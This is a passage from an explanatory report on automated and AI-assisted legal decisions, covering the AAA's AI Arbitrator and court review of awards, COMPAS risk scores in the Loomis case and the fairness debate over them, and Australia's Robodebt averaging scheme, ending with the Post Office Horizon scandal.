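The association replies that oversight comes from both parties, who consent and check the summaries, and from an experienced arbitrator, who reviews and signs every award. It says the arbitrator is responsible for finding and correcting the AI's mistakes, so accountability "stays human". An AI Governance Committee oversees compliance, ethics and the model's outputs. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke accepts much of this and describes the tool as writing drafts for a person who decides.

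These safeguards give a plasterer who agrees to the process more chances to correct the record than the tenant had at the housing tribunal. But the committee and the roster from which the system picks the arbitrator both belong to the association. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, fears that automation bias will turn arbitrators into reviewers of the machine's work instead of independent decision-makers. The public has no figures on how well arbitrators review the system's work.

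The rules also protect the arbitrator and the association from liability for anything they do or fail to do in a case. US law has long given arbitrators similar immunity so that they can decide without fear of lawsuits from the losing side. In these cases, however, the immunity also covers the software's supplier. A contractor that loses $40,000 because of a programming fault cannot recover the money from that supplier, at least under the terms it accepted.

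### How far a court can intervene

Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, US courts can set an award aside only for a few reasons, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubted that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award. There is a good argument for such narrow review, because parties choose arbitration to end a dispute quickly and would lose that benefit if courts reheard every case. But it also means that the firm has no appeal if the system and the arbitrator both miss the email approving the plaster.

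In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, which began before the AI Arbitrator existed, a consumer tried to have an award overturned because, he said, an AAA arbitrator had privately used ChatGPT to make the decision. The arbitrator had issued the 29-page award over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the final briefs. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* lists the consumer's evidence: the award mentioned facts that were not in the record, and the arbitrator had spoken of using ChatGPT for writing and of wanting to finish before a trip. The petition also relied on ChatGPT's output about who wrote the award. Valve, which runs the video game shop Steam, answered that this was conjecture and that ChatGPT is unreliable at identifying authorship, according to Esports Legal News (2025).

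A federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 without deciding who was right. The case raised no question of federal law, and the sum in dispute was below the $75,000 threshold that would otherwise have let the court hear it. The plasterer's $40,000 claim would also fall below that threshold. The association designed the tool for low-value cases, so challenges to the resulting awards will often have to go to state courts.

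In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on precedents and scholarship that did not exist. A care provider had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority, and the arbitrator had dismissed the claim because the provider missed a 90-day deadline in the contract. Under Quebec law, as under US law, courts can annul an award only on a closed list of grounds and cannot review the merits, so even a legally weak award will normally survive.

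Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains the court's reasoning. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision, so an arbitrator cannot delegate the core of the task. This arbitrator had not checked the invented authorities that were central to his award, which amounted to delegating the decision. The court did not treat the use of AI alone as a ground for annulment. The award could have stood if the arbitrator had verified the sources or if the false ones had been minor.

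The Quebec parties could prove their case from the award alone, because anyone can look up a citation and find that it does not exist. LaPaglia had to infer what the arbitrator had done in private. A party who suspects that an AAA arbitrator signed a draft without reading it would be in LaPaglia's position. The association may be able to tell from its platform whether the arbitrator changed the draft, but it decides which documents are too confidential to release, and the parties agree never to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses.

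Consent weakens the delegation argument too. The Quebec parties had never agreed to AI, whereas users of the AI Arbitrator agree to have it "make a preliminary decision". That wording may conflict with California's SB 574, signed on 30 September 2026, which bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI from 1 January 2027. The association's website says only the human arbitrator decides, but its rules call the system's output a decision. Reed Smith (2026) concluded from an earlier draft of the bill that California-based arbitrations could not use the tool. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) says the final law leaves the line between assistance and delegation unresolved. Horton says federal law might override a state's outright ban on AI in arbitration.

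### What consent settles

Consent to the AI Arbitrator makes it fair to hold the plasterer and the contractor to the result, but it does not show that the result is likely to be right. Two companies could lawfully agree to settle their dispute by tossing a coin. Neither could complain afterwards that the method involved no legal expertise, but their agreement would not be evidence that coin tosses decide construction disputes correctly.

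For many commercial parties this is enough. If $40,000 is at stake and an ordinary arbitration would cost much of that, an unproven process at a fixed price may be a sensible choice. The rules also let the parties agree on a non-binding award, so they can try the system at less risk. Still, they would choose better if they knew the system's error rate. The plasterer knows the fee, the timetable and the arbitrator's name, but cannot compare the drafts with what an unaided arbitrator would have written.

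Consent is a weaker justification for using an AI arbitrator when one side writes the contract. In its launch statement, the American Arbitration Association called participation "voluntary and fully opt-in". That is true for a contractor who can refuse after a claim arises. But according to Quinn Emanuel, parties can also agree in advance, and the association told Bloomberg Government that it expects to handle consumer and employment disputes eventually. Suppose the tenant's landlord used the same lease for all 2,000 of his flats, and it sent deposit disputes to such a system. She could refuse only by living somewhere else. The English judge Sir Geoffrey Vos has discussed consent to machine decisions in public courts, and the same problem would arise there if refusing meant a much longer wait.

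The landlord would also know much more than she would about what they were agreeing to, because he could run typical disputes through a simulator before choosing the clause. If the system let landlords win 10 percentage points more often than human arbitrators do, and he had 200 disputes a year worth $1,800 each, the clause would be worth $36,000 a year to him. It would cost each tenant an average of $180, too little to justify paying a lawyer to investigate. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance would exist wherever one party has many disputes and the other has one.

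An advance clause also commits her to rules that may change before she has a dispute, because the version in force on the day of filing governs the case. The association has already amended them once. The first version of the *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) had the arbitrator "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the AI's decision, and the association added "revising as needed" in February 2026. That change favours the parties, but later amendments might not.

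The current rules seem to let a respondent decline the AI Arbitrator after receiving a claim, but they don't specify whether this still applies if the contract already names it. In consumer and employment disputes, the association could guarantee both sides the right to decline after the dispute has begun, regardless of the contract. It could also publish how often companies win against individuals under the AI Arbitrator and under ordinary arbitration, with enough detail to compare similar cases.

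## COMPAS: a secret risk score in criminal sentencing

Unlike a contractor, who can decline the AI Arbitrator, a criminal defendant usually has no say in whether the judge sees a computer's estimate of the risk he poses. The best-known program that produces such estimates is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Its American developer, Northpointe, now called equivant, keeps the formula secret. In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as risky nearly twice as often as white ones. Two months later the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep considering the scores. The disputes over which errors count and over secrecy shaped later arguments about AI in court.

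COMPAS is much simpler than a language model, and it gives no written reasons. Outside attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a weighted sum of facts about the offender, according to *Man and machine*, a 2026 survey. The survey finds that most risk tools in use around the world still rely on classical statistics. It found only one real use of more advanced machine learning, by Pennsylvania's parole board. COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a nine-factor tool for decisions about release before trial, remain the prominent American examples. More advanced software may not help courts much here, since studies disagree about whether machine learning predicts crime any better from the few facts in a criminal record.

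### How a score reaches the judge

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Ann Walsh Bradley, 2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court opinion, describes how judges receive COMPAS scores. After a conviction, the judge can order a presentence report on the offender's background. The corrections department attaches a COMPAS assessment, which draws on the criminal file and an interview. Three bars, each scored from 1 to 10, show the risk of misconduct before trial, any new offence and a new violent offence. A separate part lists the offender's needs, such as housing or addiction treatment.

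The score describes a group of people with similar records, much as an insurer's price for young drivers reflects young drivers as a group, so it can produce odd results for individuals. Wisconsin's corrections department says that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even with no violent offence on record.

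### Eric Loomis's sentence

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement let the judge take the other three into account.

COMPAS rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its risk scores. The presentence report warned that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor nevertheless listed them among the "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced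 him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of the score had violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He said he could not check the score's accuracy because its formula was a trade secret. He also objected that the judge had relied on group data instead of sentencing him as an individual, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

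The court rejected all three arguments. It held that a judge who weighs the score alongside other factors still gives an individual sentence, and that a tool that did not account for sex would misclassify both men and women. ProPublica's data support the court's point about sex. In Broward County, Florida, which did not use the company's separate test for women, 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men rated high risk.

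The court's answer on accuracy is less convincing. Loomis had received the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, so he could have disputed an entry such as his 12 previous arrests. But if the true number was 10, he could have corrected it without learning whether the error had affected his score. He also could not have told from the answers whether the software had given a correct entry the wrong weight. David Thompson, the defence's expert, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

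A Kansas appeal court was stricter about disclosure. According to Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing*, it threw out the sentence of a defendant named Walls because he had been denied his complete assessment from another tool, the LSI-R. The two rulings suggest that a defendant can insist on seeing his own assessment but not the formula behind it.

### Permission with warnings

The Wisconsin court attached conditions. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

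- the company has kept the weighting of factors secret;
- scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- its developer intended it for corrections decisions, not sentencing.

The conditions are hard to apply. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether an offender "can be supervised safely and effectively in the community", as long as the score does not settle the matter. But when the choice is between probation and prison, that question is nearly the same as whether to imprison the offender.

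The court upheld Loomis's sentence largely because the trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. He may have been right, and Loomis's lawyer accepted that the sentence would have been unobjectionable if nobody had mentioned the score. But the war-crimes experiment showed that judges are poor at recognizing what influences their decisions.

Two justices wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack insisted that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it, a distinction that would be hard to enforce from a transcript. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court itself did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers. They had also refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief, but the majority then cited the company's guide.

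*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the warnings are unlikely to help. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" about race does not learn how serious those questions are, so the judge cannot tell how much to discount a score of 8. The comment also predicts that the score will anchor even judges who distrust it, much as the sample prison sentences did in the experiment with judges in seven countries.

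*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using fifty past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Plainer language made no difference, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were. Strong graphical warnings combined with feedback and rewards for accuracy did make participants follow the advice less, but they tended to reject it when it was closer to the truth. These were lay people deciding on bail, so judges passing sentence might respond differently, but the court had no evidence that its warnings would work.

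### ProPublica's figures and the developer's reply

Much of the concern about race came from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica used Florida's open-records laws to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County from 2013 and 2014. It kept only the people scored before trial and matched them to later criminal records. It counted an arrest or charge for a new crime within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. It treated scores of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as predictions of reoffending.

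| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, rated medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, rated low | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated medium or high, reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the third and fourth rows. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated risky. Among those who did, white defendants were much more likely to have been rated safe.

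In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion that COMPAS was racially biased. It relied on figures like those in the last row. A medium or high score was followed by a new offence about equally often for black and white defendants, so equal scores meant roughly equal risk. On this view, a judge who read the same score differently depending on a defendant's race would be discriminating.

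Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year datasets, so the reoffending rates should be read with some caution. Including too many reoffenders would also distort the last row, but it would not by itself change the third and fourth rows, because each covers only people with the same outcome.

### Why both could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' figures are linked by an equation:

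FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The terms, each calculated within one group, are:

- *p*, the base rate: the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate: the share of reoffenders rated low risk.
- FPR, the false-positive rate: the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk.

The equation follows from counting correct and wrong flags. The score correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the share of the group wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false-positive rate.

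Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have different base rates of reoffending. In both groups, 60% of the people rated high risk reoffend (PPV), and the score misses 40% of reoffenders (FNR).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and rated high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Do not reoffend but rated high risk | 200 | 120 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

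A harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to be labelled dangerous as one in group B, although a high rating indicates the same risk in both groups. The developer could advertise the 60% and a critic could object to the 40% and 17%, and both would be telling the truth.

Equalizing the two groups' false-positive rates makes the score worse on another measure. To lower group A's rate to 17% while keeping its high ratings right 60% of the time, the score would have to miss about 74% of the group's reoffenders. If the score instead flagged more people in group B until both rates were 40%, a high rating would be right 60% of the time in group A but only 39% in group B. The conflict disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

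By the same equation, the difference in base rates alone would have produced about 17 of the 21 percentage points between the two groups' false-positive rates in Broward County. If the PPV and false-negative rate for black defendants had also applied to white defendants, the false-positive rate at the white base rate would have been 27%.

The gap can still do harm despite this explanation. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone rated high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups is then the range of penalties multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. With a range of 24 months and ProPublica's figures, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about five months more on average than their white counterparts. If a high rating brought help with housing instead,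 the same gap would favour the black defendants.

The base rates can also be challenged because they count arrests and charges, not crimes. Suppose half the people in each group commit a new offence, but the police catch all the offenders in group A and only 60% of those in group B. The recorded rates are then 50% and 30%, as in the table, and a score that predicts arrests accurately will make group B look safer than it is. The developer's claim that equal scores mean equal risk would hold for arrests but not for crimes.

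### Choosing which errors matter

One common measure of reliability, which doesn't require a cut-off, is how often the score ranks a person who reoffends above one who doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. ProPublica got about 64% for COMPAS overall, and almost the same figure for black and white defendants. *Man and machine* cites a review of six pretrial tools that put them between 64% and 73%. These tools clearly beat guessing, though not by a wide margin.

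But a judge has to release or detain someone, and that requires a view about which mistake is worse. Let *k* be how many times worse it is to release a person who reoffends than to detain one who wouldn't have. Detention then does less expected harm when the risk is above:

1/(1 + *k*)

Chouldechova cites estimates of *k* from 2.6 to more than 15, which put the threshold at 28% or lower. In Broward County, 31% of people rated low risk reoffended, so even the average low-risk defendant would stay in jail. The maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people go than to punish one innocent person implies a *k* of 0.1 and a threshold of 91%, at which the average man rated high risk would go free.

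Deciding whether COMPAS is reliable enough therefore requires choosing which errors matter and how much. *Code is law* argues that judges who act on the scores implicitly leave such choices to the company's software. A legislature could make the choice openly by publishing the threshold and the reasons for it, though few politicians would want to defend that threshold.

### What secrecy prevents

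ProPublica could calculate COMPAS's error rates without the formula because it had the scores and could check which defendants were later charged with new crimes. Trade secrecy therefore does not prevent outsiders from auditing a score's overall results if the records are public. It is a greater obstacle for the individual defendant, who needs to know whether the software calculated his own score correctly.

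Secrecy also leaves basic facts in dispute. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that Northpointe derived its scores from 137 questions and had disclosed the basics of the formula but not the calculations. When researchers later described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* called this highly misleading, because most of the items concern needs and do not affect the risk score. The company may well be right, but outsiders cannot verify its claim.

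*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* used public data to infer parts of the COMPAS formula. It contradicts some of ProPublica's claims about what the formula contains and suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed. Such an error could add years to a defendant's sentence, and he would have no reason to suspect it if he found no mistake in his answers.

A company has a legitimate interest in protecting a product that cost money to develop, but what courts gain from keeping the formula secret is less clear. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. The PSA uses whole-number weights that a clerk could add up by hand. If a court insists on a secret model, cryptography could in principle let the company prove some facts about it without revealing the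 formula.

### From treatment plans to prison sentences

Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS in 2012 to help its staff supervise offenders and plan treatment. The department then attached the scores to presentence reports, so judges began to see them. ProPublica found that American courts were using risk scores at every stage, starting with setting bond amounts.

A score can be adequate for one of these purposes and unsuitable for another. If a corrections officer overestimates an offender's risk, the offender may have to attend a course he doesn't need. The same error at sentencing could add years to his time in prison. Sentences also serve purposes that COMPAS does not address, such as punishing people in proportion to what they did.

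Testing lagged behind this expansion. A 2007 report for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there and could not recommend using it on individuals. A second Californian study, in 2010, was more favourable, finding that the general score met the conventional standard but the violence score did not. New York's study was also favourable. Wisconsin had published no such study of its own population by July 2016, four years after adopting the tool. By contrast, the tribunal in the housing example tested its model on its own old cases.

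### What judges do with the scores

Field evidence, most of it about tools other than COMPAS, suggests that judges don't follow risk scores automatically. If they did, all these errors would carry over into their decisions.

*Man and machine* describes the first randomised field trial, which tested the PSA in Wisconsin. Judges received the PSA's recommendation in some of the 1,891 cases but not in the others. They followed it 70% of the time, though they would presumably have made some of the same decisions without it. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trial could have missed a modest effect, however. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on a reoffending rate near 30% is roughly four percentage points.

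Ignoring the advice may have been reasonable. In an analysis of bail decisions, the PSA's recommendations alone produced more false positives than the judges did, so following them strictly would have led to unnecessarily harsh bail. Wisconsin's corrections department likewise expects its staff to disagree with about 10% of risk assessments.

In Virginia, judges have received risk scores since 2003 under a scheme meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often overrode the recommendations and that the scores' influence declined over time. This is somewhat reassuring for people who worry about automation bias. But the overrides tended to lengthen sentences for black offenders, so judges' discretion may have added its own bias. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, there were fewer prison terms and slightly more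 reoffending.

There is less evidence about COMPAS itself. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* (Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, 2024) found that its use in Broward County reduced confinement for all groups but widened the differences between racial groups. A county that reported only the first result would be accurate but would omit the effect on racial differences, which ProPublica's readers most wanted to know about.

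Judges could do much better than they do unaided. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that bail judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. In their simulations, following an algorithm could have cut crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. These gains depend on judges following the algorithm, which helps explain why courts have seen so little of them.

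Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied how 62 bail judges overrode the algorithm's recommendations and found that a minority improved on them. *Man and machine* reports that these judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave before trial. The sample is small, but a court could cheaply repeat the exercise by recording every override with the judge's reason and later telling each judge how the people they released had behaved.

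## Robodebt: an automated debt calculation that had no basis in law

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to demand repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme used simple automation rather than machine learning. Anyone with a tax record and a calculator could have reproduced its central calculation, whereas COMPAS relied on a secret formula. The case matters here because official inquiries later obtained the emails, drafts and legal advice that show how the institution behaved. The fullest account comes from a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings.

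### How averaging created debts

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services handled policy and legislation. Human Services took the income a person's employer had reported to the tax office, divided it evenly over the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight on benefits.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and earns nothing from January to June. She claims benefits for those last 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she has no income. If her employer's record covers the whole financial year, the software divides A$26,000 by 26:

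| | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income she declared | Not on benefit | A$0 |

Her truthful reports now look false. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 (the real rules were more complicated). With an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have been entitled to only A$50, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to A$6,435.

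A man who cheated might earn the same A$26,000 in the same months, but claim benefits while he was working and declare nothing. He owes A$6,500. The software calculates a debt of A$5,850 for him too, because averaging removes the one difference between him and the woman, which is whether they were claiming benefits when they earned the money.

Cases like hers were common. Writing on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy, Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the Royal Commission, quotes a former student who had worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study. The department had averaged the student's earnings over the whole year. Whiteford also cites official figures showing that about 53% of casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

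Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts staff had worked out manually, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023). This figure does not show how large the differences were, but the department planned to bill people for exact sums, so it had good reason not to go ahead.

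### Why it was also wrong in law

The Social Security Act 1991 bases benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that people get help when they earn little. An annual total cannot show what the woman earned in a particular fortnight in March. The department therefore had no proof that she owed anything, even before anyone checked its figures against her payslips.

The Act allows averaging in a few specified circumstances, and officials could also reasonably use it when other evidence showed that someone's pay had been steady. Before Robodebt, they used it fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement. But in June 2014, Human Services staff cited one of the Act's narrow exceptions as authority for averaging in general. The Royal Commission called this a complete misunderstanding of the provision.

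The department had even less basis for charging the penalty, which required evidence that a person had failed to report a change in income. It had only the person's average income, which was not evidence of a debt, let alone of a failure to report.

### The recipient had to disprove the debt

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where an overpayment seemed most likely. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and its savings depended on using as few staff as possible. The department sent people letters telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, it averaged their income and raised a debt.

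Replying could be just as dangerous. The woman in the example might log in, see that A$26,000 was the correct total for the year, and confirm it. The system would then average that amount without having warned her that it would.

Officials defended averaging as a "last resort", used only after people had a chance to correct the data, but that chance was often of little use. Reviews went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. The staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number to push people online. In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of recipients did not respond. By 27 January 2017, according to the Royal Commission, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the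 online system.

The department also said that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. That figure included debts raised automatically because people hadn't replied, whether or not they owed the money. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, but the true rate was probably higher.

More human involvement did not solve the problem, because an official who applies an unlawful formula gets the same unlawful result as a computer. In 2015 staff ran a manual version of the scheme, which greatly increased the use of averaging. In 2017, after public criticism, the minister required a manual step before the department averaged anyone's income.

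### Legal advice that did not reach the Cabinet

In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. In February 2015 Human Services sent the proposal to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, with a note that it would need new legislation. Morrison agreed that the departments should develop the proposal.

By 3 March the draft for the Cabinet said no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March. The government expected the package containing the proposal to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

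Making the scheme legal would have meant retrospectively changing the rules under which people had received benefits. The Royal Commission thought Parliament and the public would have opposed this. The Cabinet paper left out averaging, which avoided a dispute over the change.

Later attempts to get advice also failed. In January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for a legal opinion. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's permanent head, told officials to stop working on the response because she feared what the Ombudsman might learn from it. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department neither had the opinion finalised nor acted on it.

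### Rulings that changed one debt at a time

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that the averaging was unlawful, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. Hearings at this level were private and the decisions were unpublished, according to the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

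Human Services obeyed each ruling by looking for other evidence and recalculating the debt of the person concerned, but it continued to average everyone else's income. It could have asked a higher level of the tribunal to decide whether Carney was right, and under the departments' own policies it should have referred the decisions to Social Services to consider doing so. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read one of the significant rulings.

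### How the Ombudsman came to endorse the scheme

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who examines complaints about government, began an investigation in early 2017. Social Services gave his office a new opinion in which one of the department's own lawyers said that the government could use averaged income as a last resort. The lawyer cited no statute or case. The department did not at first provide the 2014 advice.

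When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed it over but said that legislation was no longer needed because Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data. This opportunity had been part of the plan from the start. The explanation also made little sense, because giving people a chance to correct the data does not make an average count as evidence.

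The Ombudsman still chose not to question the scheme's legality. His April 2017 report criticised many practical problems but concluded that the scheme's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful, so the investigation ended up protecting the scheme. When the Ombudsman raised the question of legality again in 2018, Human Services persuaded his office to leave it out of its next report.

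He had powers to investigate, but he depended on the departments to describe their own documents honestly. An agency can also defeat oversight by withholding records, as a US agency did with SweetREX, an AI tool that judged housing regulations.

### What ministers said and did not ask

By the end of 2016 Human Services was sending 20,000 letters a week, and newspapers were running many stories about debts that were plainly wrong. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister explaining why averaging gave inaccurate results. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had raised concerns inside the department since early 2016, wrote directly to Campbell.

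Alan Tudge, the human services minister, made the online system easier to use but left averaging in place. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the Royal Commission found that he abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism. Christian Porter, the social services minister, vouched for the scheme without asking to see the legal advice behind it. Both could have discovered the 2014 opinion by asking their officials one direct question, though the officials might not have answered honestly.

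Several people who had received Robodebt demands died by suicide. The Royal Commission found that these deaths led at most to reviews of the individual cases, not to an examination of the scheme.

### The court cases that ended it

Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In March, government lawyers told Human Services that averaging could not prove Masterton's debt. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case, rather than defend its method and risk a public ruling.

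The lawyers suggested that the department also consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. In September 2019 he advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady pay. The government settled Amato's case and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income, five years after its own lawyers first warned against the practice.

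Recipients began a class action on the same day. After the Solicitor-General advised in May 2020 that the government was bound to lose part of the case, the government promised to refund about A$746 million to some 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. It also wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June, according to an overview by the financial regulator APRA (2024). The government settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start.

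The argument that won in 2019 was essentially the one in the 2014 advice and Carney's rulings, but a Federal Court judgment would have been public and much harder to confine to one person's debt.

### Consequences for officials

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate, saying in June 2024 that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. By then the Public Service Commissioner had found that seven current or former public servants had breached their obligations, and seven other cases were still open.

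The NACC reversed its decision and started an investigation in April 2025. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services while the departments were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

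Neither will face prosecution as a result. The NACC decides on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than criminal courts use, and those courts cannot admit key statements the two made during its investigation. It therefore concluded that the usable evidence was too weak to refer either to prosecutors.

The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Morrison and Campbell. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said this cleared him of misleading the Cabinet. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed the Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why a proposal that needed legislation in February no longer needed it in March. A minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt, so the two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Still, nobody at the top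 of either department or in the Cabinet has a corruption finding against them over the scheme, which lasted four years.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Britain, people went to prison because of a faulty computer system called Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office and which recorded the accounts of local branches. When Horizon wrongly showed that money was missing, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster who ran the branch of taking it.

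Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon system, published the first part of his final report in July 2025. He found that about 1,000 people had been wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 had taken their own lives as a result (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors, yet the organisation maintained that its data was always accurate. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* adds that about 236 people went to prison and that only 50 to 60 of those prosecuted were not convicted.

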